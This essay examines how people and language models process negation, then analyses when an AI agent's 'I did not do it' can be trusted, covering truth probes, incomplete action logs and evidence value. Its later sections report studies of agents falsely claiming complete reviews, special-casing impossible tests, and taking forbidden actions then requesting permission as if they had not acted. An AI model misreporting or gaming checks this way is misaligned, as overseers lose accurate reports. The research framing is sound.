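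If people fuse "not tidy" into "messy", the lost keys should be easier to judge than the folded clothes. If they store "tidy" with a negation tag, the clothes should be easier. Mayo and colleagues found that people were faster with behaviour that fitted the negated description when the trait had a ready opposite. Otherwise, the negated description made people think more readily of behaviour that fitted the trait it denied. Kaup and colleagues are more cautious about the second result, calling the findings for traits such as "responsible" ambiguous.

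Based on these results, "John's eyes are not blue" should behave like "not romantic", because blue has no single opposite. A reader would keep "blue" in mind, tagged as negated.

If people store a tag, they may also lose it. Mayo, Schul and Rosenthal (2014) cite evidence that people who process "not-X" tend to lose the "not" and remember X. In one study they describe, by Klaus Fiedler's group, people watched a video of an apartment and then correctly said that they had not seen certain objects, such as a hat rack. After 20 minutes of another task, they mistakenly recognised these objects more often than absent objects they had not been asked about. But the question alone may have made the hat rack familiar, even if nobody lost a tag. In a 1975 study, however, participants made the kind of error that the fusion model would predict, recalling "X is not warm" as "X is cold".

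A negated concept can stay active in people's minds even when they understand the sentence correctly. One experiment found that "The instrument was not sharp" brought the word "piercing" to mind as readily as "The instrument was sharp" did. Giora (2007) uses a Hebrew slogan to question the assumption that "not" always removes the negated concept from a reader's mind.

### How far "not hot" moves towards "cold"

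The experiments so far treat a negated word as encoded in one of two ways, but many adjectives describe points on a scale. In *Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives*, Zuanazzi, Ripollés and colleagues (2024) measured how far "not" moves an interpretation along such a scale. In an online experiment, 78 people read phrases built from six pairs of opposites, such as "really good" and "not hot", one word at a time. They marked the meaning with a cursor on a scale such as cold to hot, and the researchers recorded the cursor's path.

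For positive phrases, people moved the cursor towards the adjective's side of the scale from about 300 milliseconds after the adjective appeared, and kept it on that side. For negated phrases, they moved it towards the adjective's side between 450 and 580 milliseconds, and turned towards the opposite side only from 700 milliseconds. On average, they placed negated phrases such as "not hot" nearer the middle of the scale than opposite adjectives such as "cold", and their placements of negated phrases varied more.

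Because participants got feedback on their answers, they could have learned during the experiment where to put "not hot". The researchers repeated the experiment with 55 new people, gave them no feedback on interpretation, and found the same pattern.

Zuanazzi and colleagues conclude that negation weakens an adjective's meaning instead of inverting it. The cursor's final position supports the claim that "not hot" does not simply become "cold", but it fits more than one account of what "not hot" means. Something that is not hot may be warm, cool or cold, so a person who has to choose one point for all of these has good reason to choose one near the middle. We would expect this whether "not hot" means "at some other temperature on the scale" or only rejects "hot" and leaves the reader to guess.

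The researchers also recorded brain activity with magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields. They trained a decoder, a program that learns to tell from these recordings which end of the scale an adjective belongs to. Within 600 milliseconds of the adjective's appearance, the decoder could still identify negated adjectives at better than chance, though less accurately than positive ones. If "not" had inverted the representation, the decoder should have classified "not hot" as "cold". In the mouse experiment, however, people did not turn towards the opposite until 700 milliseconds, so the decoding may mainly reflect brain activity before that turn.

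### The effect of context, and what toddlers understand

Most of these experiments present negated sentences with no context. Peter Wason argued in 1965 that negation is easier to understand when it corrects something a person might plausibly believe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people therefore process "The whale is not a fish" more easily than "The whale is not a bird".

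*"Not" in the brain and behavior* (Coopmans, Mai and Martin, 2024), a commentary on the study by Zuanazzi's group, gives the example of a child who holds a finger very close to a sibling's arm and says "I'm not touching them". The statement would be just as true if the child were in another room, but nobody would have a reason to say it there.

The linguists Ye Tian and Richard Breheny use this kind of point to explain why people who read "The door is not open" think of an open door. They propose that a reader tries to work out what question a speaker is answering as well as what the speaker is claiming. When the sentence appears without context, the most likely question is whether the door is open, so the reader thinks of an open door even if "not" itself does not require it.

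Their group tested this by putting a question before each reply. In some trials the question was "Is the apple peeled?" and the reply was "It isn't". In others the question was "Which one isn't peeled?" and the reply was "The apple". Both replies claim that the apple is not peeled, and participants had to check the claim against a picture of two pieces of fruit. After the yes-or-no question, people verified true positive replies faster than false ones, but they were no faster with true negative replies than with false ones. After the "which" question, they verified true replies faster than false ones, whether positive or negative. Many of the same people showed different patterns for the two kinds of question.

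Negative replies still took longer than positive ones after either question, so context does not explain the whole delay. But context seems to influence whether people check a negated claim by considering the positive one first. So if readers first think of an open door, that is weaker evidence that "not" means rejecting the claim that the door is open. A defender of Price's account could still welcome the result, because if people developed "not" to object to claims, a reader who meets an isolated "not" would naturally look for the claim that someone is objecting to.

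Price's account also suggests that children should be able to deny claims before they master "not". Feiman, Mody, Sanborn and Carey (2017), in *What Do You Mean, No?*, hid a ball in either a bucket or a truck and gave toddlers clues such as "It's not in the bucket". Children could use these clues only after the age of two, long after they had begun to say "no". This fits Price's account only loosely, because a one-year-old who says "no" is often refusing food or a bath rather than denying a claim. The task also can't show whether successful children thought "truck" or only ruled out "bucket", because with two hiding places either would lead them to the ball.

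### Negated prompts in language models

A language model learns from large amounts of text to predict words. Kassner and Schütze (2020), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, gave models such as Google's BERT pairs of sentences with a missing word. A good answer for "Birds can ___" is "fly", but the models tended to give the same answers for "Birds cannot ___". In the psychologists' terms, the models seem to use the schema without its negation tag.

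The finding is now mainly of historical interest, and it does not show that a current chatbot would make the same mistake. These models were small by current standards and were trained to predict words in text, not to answer questions truthfully. "Fly" often appears near "birds", so a model that relied on such associations would predict it after both "can" and "cannot".

More recent models had similar trouble with pictures. Alhamoud and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, tested models that relate images to text. Their benchmark, NegBench, has about 79,000 examples in 18 variations, drawn from photographs, videos and medical images. In some tasks, a model had to find an image that contained one thing but not another. In others, it had to choose the right caption from several, some of them negated, and many models did no better than chance.

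The researchers then trained CLIP, a widely used model of this kind, on millions of artificial captions that contained negations. It found the right image for negated queries about 10 per cent more often, and its accuracy on the multiple-choice questions rose by about 28 per cent. At least part of the problem therefore lay in the original training captions. People who caption photographs seldom mention what is absent from them. A caption such as "no hippopotamus" would also be true of almost any photograph, so a model has no particular appearance to associate with it.

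Wrong answers show that "not" had too little effect on a model's output, but the model could still have encoded the relevant information internally. To find out how a model encodes "not", researchers examine its internal activity.

### Probes and the consistency condition

As a language model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these numbers, much as Zuanazzi and colleagues trained a decoder on brain recordings. To build a probe for truth, they give the model many statements that they know to be true or false, record the numbers *h* from one layer, and look for weights *w* and a constant *b* such that

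- *p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The researchers then test the probe on new statements. If it succeeds, the model's activity contains information that lets a simple classifier separate those statements, but the model may not use this information when it produces text.

Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to find such a probe without telling it which statements were true. They paired each question with the answer "yes" and with the answer "no". Call the results *x*⁺ and *x*⁻. If one is true, the other is false, so the probabilities that a probe assigns to them should add up to one. Burns and colleagues trained their probe to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the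 pairs:

- *L* = [*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + [min(*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻))]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve this by assigning 0.5 to everything, so the second term penalises it unless one probability is close to zero. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The researchers also adjusted the numbers for the "yes" and "no" versions separately, so the probe could not succeed just by detecting which word came last. Across six models and ten sets of questions, their method was on average about four percentage points more accurate than asking the models directly.

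The condition applies to contradictories but not to contraries such as "John's eyes are blue" and "John's eyes are brown", whose probabilities may add up to less than one. It also fails if neither statement is true, as Strawson's view implies for claims about a file that never existed. Where it holds, defenders of both the positive-state view and the denial view can accept it, because it does not specify what makes a negated statement true.

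The condition does not determine which statements are true, because if one probe satisfies it perfectly, so does another that assigns every statement one minus the original probability. Wittgenstein similarly observed that "p" and "~p" could swap meanings. Researchers need further information to decide which end of the probe's scale stands for truth.

### Why probes failed on negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested the method of Burns and colleagues and a probe by Azaria and Mitchell that learns from statements labelled true or false. When they trained Azaria and Mitchell's probe on positive statements and tested it on negated ones, it performed poorly, and sometimes worse than chance. A probe that reliably does worse than chance has learned something that correlates with truth in positive statements and with falsehood in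 negated ones. Levinstein and Herrmann suggest that such probes may detect a property that merely accompanies truth in the training data, such as being widely believed.

They found a different problem with the unlabelled method: it could achieve a low loss and still classify statements badly. Farquhar and colleagues (2023) explain how this can happen in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*. A probe can reach zero loss by tracking any feature of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal. It could assign 1 to the "yes" version and 0 to the "no" version when the question mentions an animal, and the reverse when it does not, regardless of which answer is true. When the researchers added an irrelevant word, "banana" or "shed", to the end of their prompts, the method often found a probe that detected the word instead of the correct answer.

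Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth Is Universal*, offered an explanation of why probes trained on positive statements fail on negated ones. They found that two directions in a model's activity carry information about truth. Along the general truth direction, *t*_G, true statements differ from false ones in the same way whether or not they contain "not". Along the polarity-sensitive direction, *t*_P, the difference reverses in negated statements. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *s* be 1 for a positive statement and −1 for a negated one. For statements on a given topic, with an average activity of μ, the activity is approximately

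- *h* ≈ μ + τ *t*_G + τ*s* *t*_P

| Statement | τ (is the statement true?) | *s* (is it positive?) | τ*s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The last column is 1 whenever Paris is in the country mentioned, whether or not the statement contains "not". Activity along *t*_P therefore tracks the truth of the claim without "not", while activity along *t*_G tracks the truth of the whole statement. This resembles the schema-plus-tag model, in which the positive claim remains available alongside the "not". But both directions are present in the same activity, so they do not show that the model evaluated the positive claim first.

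The formula also shows when a probe will fail. In positive statements, true and false differ along *t*_G + *t*_P, so a probe trained only on these may learn that direction. In negated statements, they differ along *t*_G − *t*_P. How well the probe works on negated statements depends on how far the two directions agree:

- (*t*_G + *t*_P) · (*t*_G − *t*_P) = |*t*_G|² − |*t*_P|²

If *t*_G is longer than *t*_P, the probe still tends to rank true negated statements above false ones. It does no better than chance if the two are equally long, and worse than chance if *t*_P is longer.

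Bürger and colleagues trained on positive and negated statements together, which let them separate the two directions and use *t*_G to detect truth. Their classifier distinguished simple true statements from false ones with 94 per cent accuracy, and they found the same pair of directions in models from several developers. Levinstein and Herrmann's result therefore no longer shows that probes for truth must fail on negation, but it is still a good reason not to trust a probe trained only on positive statements.

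Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, found that not every model they tested had a consistent truth direction, but more capable ones tended to, especially for negation. In those models, probes trained on simple statements also worked on negated and other logically complex ones. Most of this research uses short factual statements and openly available models much smaller than the leading systems of 2026, so it may not describe how those systems encode "not".

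Even a complete account of how people and models encode "not" would not by itself tell us what the word means. Mathews, Hunt and MacLeod found two groups of readers who handled the same negative sentences in different ways, yet both groups could correctly say which pictures made the sentences true. If a sentence's meaning depended on how a reader encoded it, the two groups would have understood "The star is not above the plus" differently, even though they agreed about which pictures made it true. Millikan's account does not require anyone to think of the actual colour of John's eyes, so it would not count against her if a probe found no trace of "brown" when a model processed "John's eyes are not blue".

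## How an AI system arrives at "I did not do it"

Suppose a user asks an AI agent "Did you delete the file?" and it answers "No". It may have looked in the folder and found the file still there. It may have searched its action record and found no deletion. Training may have made "No" the likely answer to such questions, whatever the agent did. Or the agent may represent that it deleted the file and still answer "No".

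A person asked whether she did something can usually draw on her memory. Most AI agents cannot do this in the same way, because a language model's weights, the numbers set by training, normally do not change while it works. An agent's past actions can affect its answer only through text or other data it still has, such as its action record, or through traces in the world, such as a missing file.

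### Finding a state that excludes the action

An agent that finds a file still in its folder has some evidence that it did not delete the file, even if no one kept a record of its actions.

An agent can also rule out an action if it lacked the permission or means to do it. If it had permission to read a folder but not to change it, it could not have deleted anything there. If its computer had no network connection, it could not have emailed the file to anyone.

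The answer "I did not do it" can be false if the agent has misidentified the state it relies on, or if that state does not rule out the action. For example, the file in the folder may be a new one with the same name as the one the agent deleted, or the agent may have had wider permissions an hour earlier. Reading a file often leaves no state that would show whether it was read, so an agent asked whether it read the file will usually have to search its record.

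### Searching the record

A railway timetable lists the trains that run and leaves out those that do not. A passenger who finds no 3:15 to Oxford concludes that there isn't one. In 1978 the computer scientist Raymond Reiter named the principle behind such conclusions the closed-world assumption. Let *D* be a record together with any rules for drawing conclusions from it, and let *p* be a simple positive claim, such as "The agent deleted the file". Writing *D* ⊢ *p* for "*p* can be derived from *D*", the principle is:

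- If *D* ⊬ *p*, conclude not-*p*.

This is sound if the record is complete for claims of that kind, which means:

- If *p* is true, then *D* ⊢ *p*.

Unless the record is complete, failing to derive *p* from it shows only that the record does not establish *p*. So "I found no record of a deletion" is a weaker claim than "I did not delete the file", but an agent can easily move from the first to the second without noticing.

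Also in 1978, Keith Clark described a way for a program to draw such conclusions, called negation as failure. The program tries to derive *p*, and if every attempt ends in failure, it concludes not-*p*. An agent that stops halfway through a long record has not met this condition, because some of its attempts are unfinished. Clark justified the inference by reading the rules in a database as "if and only if". For example, "The agent deleted the file if there is an entry for the deletion" becomes "The agent deleted the file if and only if there is an entry for the deletion". The "only if" adds the assumption that the rules are complete, so if there is no entry, the agent did not delete the file.

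Conclusions of this kind are provisional, because a single new entry can overturn "The agent did not delete the file". In ordinary logic, a new premise never invalidates a conclusion that already followed. The closed-world assumption can also produce a contradiction. Suppose an entry reads "Either the main agent or its helper deleted the file". We cannot derive that the main agent did it, so under the assumption we conclude that it did not, and we conclude the same about the helper. Together, these two conclusions contradict the entry. Reiter showed that this cannot happen in databases restricted to simple facts and if-then rules of a certain form, but agents often keep their notes in ordinary English, which has no such restriction.

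People use a more selective version of the same inference. Someone who doesn't remember riding in a hot-air balloon can be confident that she never has, because she would remember it. But not remembering that she posted a letter on a certain Tuesday last spring is little evidence that she didn't. The psychologist Simona Ghetti, who studies memory for non-occurrence, has found that people consider how memorable an event would have been when they decide whether it happened. They assume only that they would remember events of that kind, not that their memory is complete.

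An agent could reason similarly. If it keeps only a summary of its earlier work, the summary would probably mention deleting a whole database but might well omit deleting one temporary file. If the summary mentions neither, the agent has good reason to deny deleting the database, but not to deny deleting the file. This reasoning depends on how the summary was made, which the agent may not know.

### An honest answer that is false

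Language models can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so during long tasks the software running an agent may replace older entries in the agent's record with a summary. Suppose an agent starts work at 10:00, and at 10:40 the software summarises everything the agent has done. At 11:00 the user asks, "Did you delete any of my files?"

| Time | What happened | What the agent's record contains at 11:00 |
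|---|---|---|
| 10:05 | The agent deleted an old draft that it took for a duplicate | "Tidied the project folder" |
| 10:20 | The agent asked a second agent to free some disk space | "Delegated disk clean-up" |
| 10:25 | The second agent deleted a folder of interviews | "2 GB freed" |
| 10:50 | The agent wrote a report | A full entry |

The agent searches its record, finds no deletion and answers "No". This answer is false, because the agent did delete the draft, but it is not concealing anything. If it had answered at 10:30, before the software summarised its record, it would have found the entry for 10:05 and said "Yes".

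Suppose the agent had left the draft alone. Whether "No" was true would then depend on what "you" meant. The main agent would not have deleted anything, but a user whose interviews had disappeared would probably have been asking about the whole system. The main agent could have a complete record of its own actions that didn't include what the second agent did.

The agent could have given a better answer from the same record: "I have deleted nothing since 10:40. I have only a summary of what I did before that, and I asked another agent to free some disk space." This answer leaves open whether anyone deleted a file and shows the user where to look.

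Keeping every entry would not entirely remove the problem. If the agent does not know what a script does, it cannot infer a deletion from the entry "ran the clean-up script", even though running that script caused the deletion.

### How the choice of verb affects the answer

Suppose an agent runs a formatting program that changes the spacing in a contract but none of the words. The user asks, "Did you modify the contract?" If "modify" means changing the wording, the agent can truthfully say "No". But the user may have wanted to know whether the file was still identical to the one her client approved, and in that case the answer would mislead her.

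"Access" is similarly ambiguous. An agent might search a folder for the word "invoice" using a program that opens every file, including the user's diary, and returns only the lines that contain the word. If the diary contains no such line, none of its text reaches the agent. "I did not access the diary" is then true if accessing a file means receiving its contents, and false if opening it is enough.

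An agent can also mislead by answering with a narrower verb than the user's. Anyone who reads a file accesses it, but it is possible to access a file without reading it, for example to check its size. Negation reverses the direction of the inference:

- If the agent read the diary, it accessed the diary.
- If the agent did not access the diary, it did not read the diary.

An agent can access a diary without reading it, so "I did not access the diary" is a stronger denial than "I did not read the diary". A user who asks about access and is told "I did not read it" may not notice that the agent has denied less than she asked about. The agent may have chosen "read" to hide something, or because its training favoured reassuring answers.

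### Answers that training has made likely

An agent can also answer without checking anything. Developers train a language model to predict text, then train it on examples of good answers and reward it for answers that people prefer. If the assistants in those examples almost always say they have done nothing wrong, the model may become likely to answer "No" whether or not that is true.

Some of the best evidence that models learn stock denials concerns consciousness rather than actions. DeTure (2026), in *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, analysed 4,595 conversations with 115 models, about 40 for each. Every conversation had three turns:

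1. The user asked the model what creative writing prompt it would choose purely for its own enjoyment.
2. The model wrote a response to that prompt.
3. The user asked it to describe the quality of its thinking while it wrote, and to rate this on 16 scales, such as from "automatic" to "intentional".

In the first turn, a response counted as a denial if the model explicitly said that it had no preferences. In the third turn, the same kind of label applied to what the model said about its experience. Another language model assigned the labels, and people checked a random sample. Hedging had a separate label, but DeTure concedes that the scheme can count a response as a denial when the model calls the question uncertain.

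Models denied having preferences in 11.4 per cent of conversations and denied experience in 18 per cent, but rates varied widely between models. Models in Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 family denied in 82 to 95 per cent of conversations at both stages, while Meta's Llama models almost never did. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 went from 5 per cent in the first turn to 85 per cent in the third. DeTure takes the differences between developers as a sign that denial reflects company policy.

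None of this shows that the denials are false. Nobody knows whether any of these models is conscious, and DeTure says the study measures whether models' reports are coherent, not accurate. Even the charge of incoherence is debatable. A model that says it has no preferences and then supplies a prompt may only be doing what the user asked, as a program that picked prompts at random would. It may also tend to choose some prompts over others without enjoying any of them.

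DeTure argues further that if a model has learned to misrepresent itself in this way, we cannot trust what it reports about anything else, including files. The main support is other research in which models trained to write insecure code also began to behave badly in unrelated tasks. But it is not established that stock denials of consciousness are dishonest. DeTure's study also did not test whether models that give these denials make more false claims about other things, though it proposes this as future work.

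### Where the stock denial comes from

In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) traced denials of consciousness back through the training of two families of small models whose developers had published their training data or close equivalents. The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurred in the 383 billion tokens, or word-sized pieces of text, used to train the older family, Pythia. It occurred 0.28 times per billion tokens in a collection close to the one used for the newer family, OLMo 2, and about 2,664 times per billion in the example dialogues that the developers later used to turn OLMo 2 into an assistant.

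Before OLMo 2 was trained on these dialogues, it gave "feelings" a probability of about 0.001 as the next word after "As an AI language model, I don't have", and afterwards about 0.25. A further stage of training, on pairs of answers with one marked as better, halved how often the model claimed to be conscious or to have some other inner state when asked directly.

The finished model's answer depended heavily on how the question was asked. It answered no to "Are you conscious?" in 23 of 25 trials, but yes in 19 of 25 when instructed to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly. Claims of inner states were also more frequent when Šekrst removed the hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak.

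Šekrst argues that a self-report is evidence of the state it describes only if "I" refers to the system that produced the report and that state helped to produce it. When someone says it is raining, her statement is evidence of rain because the rain is part of why she said it. A recording of the same words is not evidence of today's weather. Since nobody has shown that AI models' denials of being conscious depend on the states they describe, Šekrst concludes that these denials are no better as evidence than claims to be conscious. The denials could still be true, just as a recording of "It is raining" could play while it is raining.

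The largest of these models had only 1.4 billion parameters, so the findings may not hold for current systems, which are much larger and go through much more training of this kind. But the findings do show that a model can get a habit of denial from about 0.65 billion tokens of chosen dialogues that it did not get from four trillion tokens of earlier training text.

Reports of actions are easier to test than reports of consciousness because researchers can control whether an agent acts, but not whether a model is conscious. They can have an agent delete a file in half of its runs, fully record each run, and ask at the end, in the same words each time, whether it deleted the file. If it says "No" equally often whether or not it did, the deletion does not affect its answer. Šekrst's results suggest, though they do not show, that "You didn't delete anything, did you?" would be a bad way to ask.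 OLMo 2 agreed 92 per cent of the time when the prompt already stated that it had no inner life.

### What a trained "no" represents

According to Millikan, a representation's meaning depends on which effects of earlier representations of the same kind explain why that kind is still in use. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) apply theories like this to the question of how a language model trained only on text could represent anything beyond patterns in text.

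They propose that the system's internal states must carry information about the world, and that the system must have acquired the function of using that information. They think text can satisfy the first condition because the people who wrote it were in contact with the world. Most people have never been near enriched uranium either, but they can think about it because of what others have told them.

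The second condition is harder to satisfy, because a model that only predicts the next word succeeds or fails by how well it matches text. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that training on human feedback can satisfy it. People rank several of a model's answers to the same question, often using truthfulness as one of the standards. Developers train a second model to predict these rankings, then adjust the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. On their view, because the truth of an answer depends on the world, this training gives the model the function of saying what is true, so it misrepresents when it says something false.

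Their argument works best when the people ranking the answers can tell which are true. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality (2024)* describes this training as making a model more likely to produce outputs that people have labelled as true, and people sometimes apply the label wrongly. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that such training directs a model's representations towards human beliefs instead of the world. On that view, a model whose raters all shared a mistake would succeed in training by repeating it.

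None of these works discusses an agent's reports of its actions, but we can extend the argument to such reports. Suppose an agent completes 100 practice tasks and deletes a file in ten of them. After each task, someone asks whether it deleted anything. The table compares always answering "No" with answering correctly from a full record.

| How the raters assign rewards | Rewards for always saying "No" | Rewards for answering from the record |
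|---|---|---|
| They check the record and reward true answers | 90 | 100 |
| They cannot check, and reward "No" because it is reassuring | 100 | 90 |

In the first case, training favours answering from the record because those answers match what happened. The function of "No" is then to report that the agent deleted nothing, and a false "No" fails to perform that function. In the second case, training favours "No" because raters like it, whether or not the agent deleted anything. It is then hard to see why "No" should have the function of reporting anything about files. Its function might be to gain approval instead.

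Real training probably mixes the two, because raters can check some answers but not others. Nobody can check a denial of consciousness, so this feedback gives us no reason to think that such a denial has the function of being true. Raters can check a denial of a deletion if they have a complete record. But if the record leaves out what a second agent did, even careful raters will reward the main agent for a "No" that matches the record but not the state of the user's files.

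It is also unclear which part of such a system has the representations. In a later post on their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether it is the language model, one of its planning components or the whole system, and suggest that different parts might acquire content in different ways. They add that the content of a model's states may not match any human concept. An agent might represent something like "an answer that will not cause trouble", which would fit the second row of the table better than "I deleted nothing".

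The agent's answer still has meaning for the user because, on Millikan's account, an English sentence gets its meaning from its use among English speakers. "I did not delete the file" is therefore false if the agent deleted the file, whatever the agent's training rewarded. The theory leaves open only whether the agent's own states represent what the sentence means.

The positive-state view still depends on the claim that the record is complete, even in the case most favorable to Coelho Mollo and Millière. Training can give "No" the function of reporting that nothing was deleted, but it does not identify a positive state that rules out a deletion.

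### Representing "yes" and saying "no"

An agent may also represent that it deleted the file and still deny doing so. Finding the deletion in its record is not enough to establish this, because the agent may have overlooked the entry, failed to connect it with the question, or given a stock answer without using the record.

Some philosophers would also ask whether the agent has beliefs to contradict. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs (2024)* proposes conditions that an internal state must meet to count as a belief. *Are language models rational? (2024)* argues that a model trained only to predict text may have no beliefs, because its internal states are not meant to be true, but that rewarding truthful answers can change this. If so, training a model to tell the truth may also make it capable of lying.

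An agent's other behaviour can provide evidence that it represents an action it denies. Suppose it tells the user that it deleted nothing, then quietly restores a deleted file from a backup before she opens the folder. That would be hard to explain unless it represented the deletion somewhere. A note in its written reasoning that the user should not find out about the deletion would be stronger evidence.

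Researchers can also look inside the model, although probes meant to detect truth have often detected something else. Šekrst discusses a 2025 study by Berg and colleagues, who suppressed internal features linked to deception and role play and found that models claimed to have experiences more often. Šekrst thinks the models making these claims may only have been reproducing the way people describe themselves, so the result doesn't establish that their earlier denials were lies. The intervention shows that the features affect models' statements about themselves, but not that models represent themselves as conscious.

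To avoid this problem, Šekrst requires researchers to identify an internal state independently of the reports it is supposed to explain. An experiment by Lindsey, which Šekrst cites, provides some evidence that reports can depend on such states. Researchers inserted representations of known concepts into models' activity, and the best models correctly reported them about 20 per cent of the time.

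The requirement is easier to meet for a deleted file than for consciousness, because researchers know in which runs the agent deleted the file. They can look for an internal state that is present after a deletion and absent otherwise, even when the agent answers "No" in both cases. Finding such a state would not prove concealment, since the model might carry the information without using it. But if removing the state stopped the agent from secretly restoring the file, that would be good reason to think the agent had represented the deletion when it denied deleting the file.

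## How much an AI system's denial is worth as evidence

When a user asks an AI agent whether it deleted her file, she usually doesn't see how it arrived at its answer. The agent may have searched a full record, or it may have given the answer that its training made likely. She can still treat the answer as evidence, as a doctor treats a test result, if she has some idea how often such answers are wrong.

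### What a denial does to the odds

A denial is evidence that a system did not do something only if systems that did not do it are more likely to deny it than systems that did. Let *V* stand for "the system did it" and *D* for "the system denies it". Bayes' theorem gives the probability of *V* after a denial:

- P(*V* | *D*) = P(*D* | *V*) P(*V*) / [P(*D* | *V*) P(*V*) + P(*D* | not-*V*) P(not-*V*)]

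P(*D* | *V*) is the false-denial rate, the share of cases in which a system did something and, when asked, says it did not.

Suppose that agents break a certain rule in 5 per cent of tasks, and that an agent that has not broken it denies doing so 99 per cent of the time. In 10,000 tasks, the 9,500 without a violation produce 9,405 true denials. If the false-denial rate (the share of violations that agents deny) is 80 per cent, the other 500 tasks produce 400 false denials, so a denial lowers the chance of a violation only from 5 per cent to about 4.1 per cent. If the rate is 5 per cent, there are only 25 false denials, and a denial lowers the chance to about 0.3 per cent.

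The table adds the case of a user whose file has disappeared and who thinks the agent and a colleague are equally likely to have deleted it. The last column assumes that the agent admits the violation if it does not deny it.

| Chance of a violation before asking | False-denial rate | Chance after a denial | Chance after an admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 4.1% | 51% |
| 5% | 5% | 0.3% | 83% |
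| 50% | 80% | 45% | 95% |
| 50% | 5% | 4.8% | 99% |

A denial can be almost certainly true and still be worthless as evidence. Anthropic reports that its internal monitoring caught Claude Opus 5 trying to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of completions (individual outputs). This is not a rate per task, since a long task contains many completions and monitoring may miss some attempts. But if violations were that rare, nearly every denial would be true, even from a system that always denied violations. The user's confidence would come entirely from the rarity of violations, and asking the system would add nothing.

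The assumption that 99 per cent of innocent systems deny the violation also matters, because some agents admit to falsehoods that researchers cannot find. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of persuasion and deception between AI agents, researchers asked agents after an interaction whether they had said anything they believed to be false. In 2,768 transcripts, the agent admitted to a falsehood although the researchers' first check had found none. After re-checking the statements the agents listed, the researchers found that in 1,973 of these transcripts the agent had named no verifiable falsehood. Some of these agents may have been admitting to real falsehoods that nobody could check. But if only 70 per cent of innocent systems denied the violation, compared with 80 per cent of guilty ones, a denial would slightly raise the chance of a violation, from 5 to about 5.7 per cent.

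Asking the same question ten times does not produce ten pieces of evidence unless the errors in the answers are independent. An agent whose record is missing the entry for a deletion will probably say "No" every time it is asked whether it made that deletion.

### Leaving something out

An agent that says nothing about a violation has not denied it, but a reader may form the same false belief as if it had. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents mislead readers about unfinished work. The researchers gave twelve models five tasks that each involved reviewing a set of files, such as checking a billing service's code for security faults, and asked the agents to explain how they had scoped their reviews. Each set was small enough for the models to read in full. The researchers then compared each agent's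 final report with the transcript of its actions. They counted a file as covered if the agent had seen at least one line that appeared in no other file.

Even by this lenient standard, agents covered every file in only 366 of 1,140 runs. In their reports on the other 774 runs, agents admitted the gap in 152, did not mention it in 213, and claimed a complete review in 409. "I reviewed every file" implies "There is no file that I did not review", so these 409 reports come close to false denials. They need not be lies, since an agent may lose track of which files it has opened. But they hid real failures, because agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had covered every file.

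Models also mislead in different ways. After an incomplete review, Grok-4.6 left the gap unmentioned 66 per cent of the time and claimed a complete review 10 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 5 never misled by omission alone, but it claimed a complete review 59 per cent of the time. A test that counted only explicit falsehoods would make Grok-4.6 look much more honest than Opus 5, even though Grok-4.6 misled more often.

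An agent that volunteers nothing may still tell the truth when asked. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) used programming tasks with tests that no correct solution could pass, so any pass had to be a cheat. Three Claude models cheated 55 times, always by writing code that made an exception for the impossible test. They mentioned this while working in only 2 of the 55 runs, and in most of the others they wrote nothing for the user to read. When Ghosh then asked for a final report on what they had changed, why, and anything the user should know, all 55 reports disclosed the exception.

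### Denying it when asked

Ghosh's reports contain no false denials, but this does not establish that the rate is zero. If it were 5 per cent, the chance of seeing none in 55 cases would still be about 6 per cent. The conditions were also favourable, because the models still had the whole conversation available and the request for "anything they should know" invited disclosure.

Other agents did much worse in the tests in *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026). The tasks involved actions such as exporting data or granting someone access to a system. Each task had two versions that differed in one fact, such as a line in a company policy, which determined whether the agent was allowed to take the action. The tools were simulated, and the environment logged every action. At the end of each run, the agent reported to the user, and an AI judge compared the report with the log.

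The researchers tested four models with public weights and looked at runs in which the agent had read the decisive fact before acting. The first two columns of figures in the table are their measurements. The last column shows the result of applying Bayes' theorem to them, treating every false report as a denial and again assuming that innocent agents deny a violation 99 per cent of the time.

| Model | Runs with a violation | False reports after a violation | Chance of a violation after a denial |
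|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 13% | 5% | 0.7% |
| gpt-oss | 5% | 7% | 0.4% |
| Muse Glimmer | 3% | 71% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3.8 | 2% | 46% | 0.9% |

Gemma-4 broke the rules more than four times as often as Muse Glimmer, but a denial from Muse Glimmer would give a user more reason to worry. The last column is only a rough guide, because the agents were writing general reports instead of answering a direct question about the action. The judge was also wrong about one in ten of the reports it labelled false.

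In many of the false reports, the agent took the forbidden action and then asked for permission as if it had not yet acted. When refused, it reported that it had been unable to complete the task. Across 1,081 violations, agents that asked for permission after acting gave a false report 70 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for the others.

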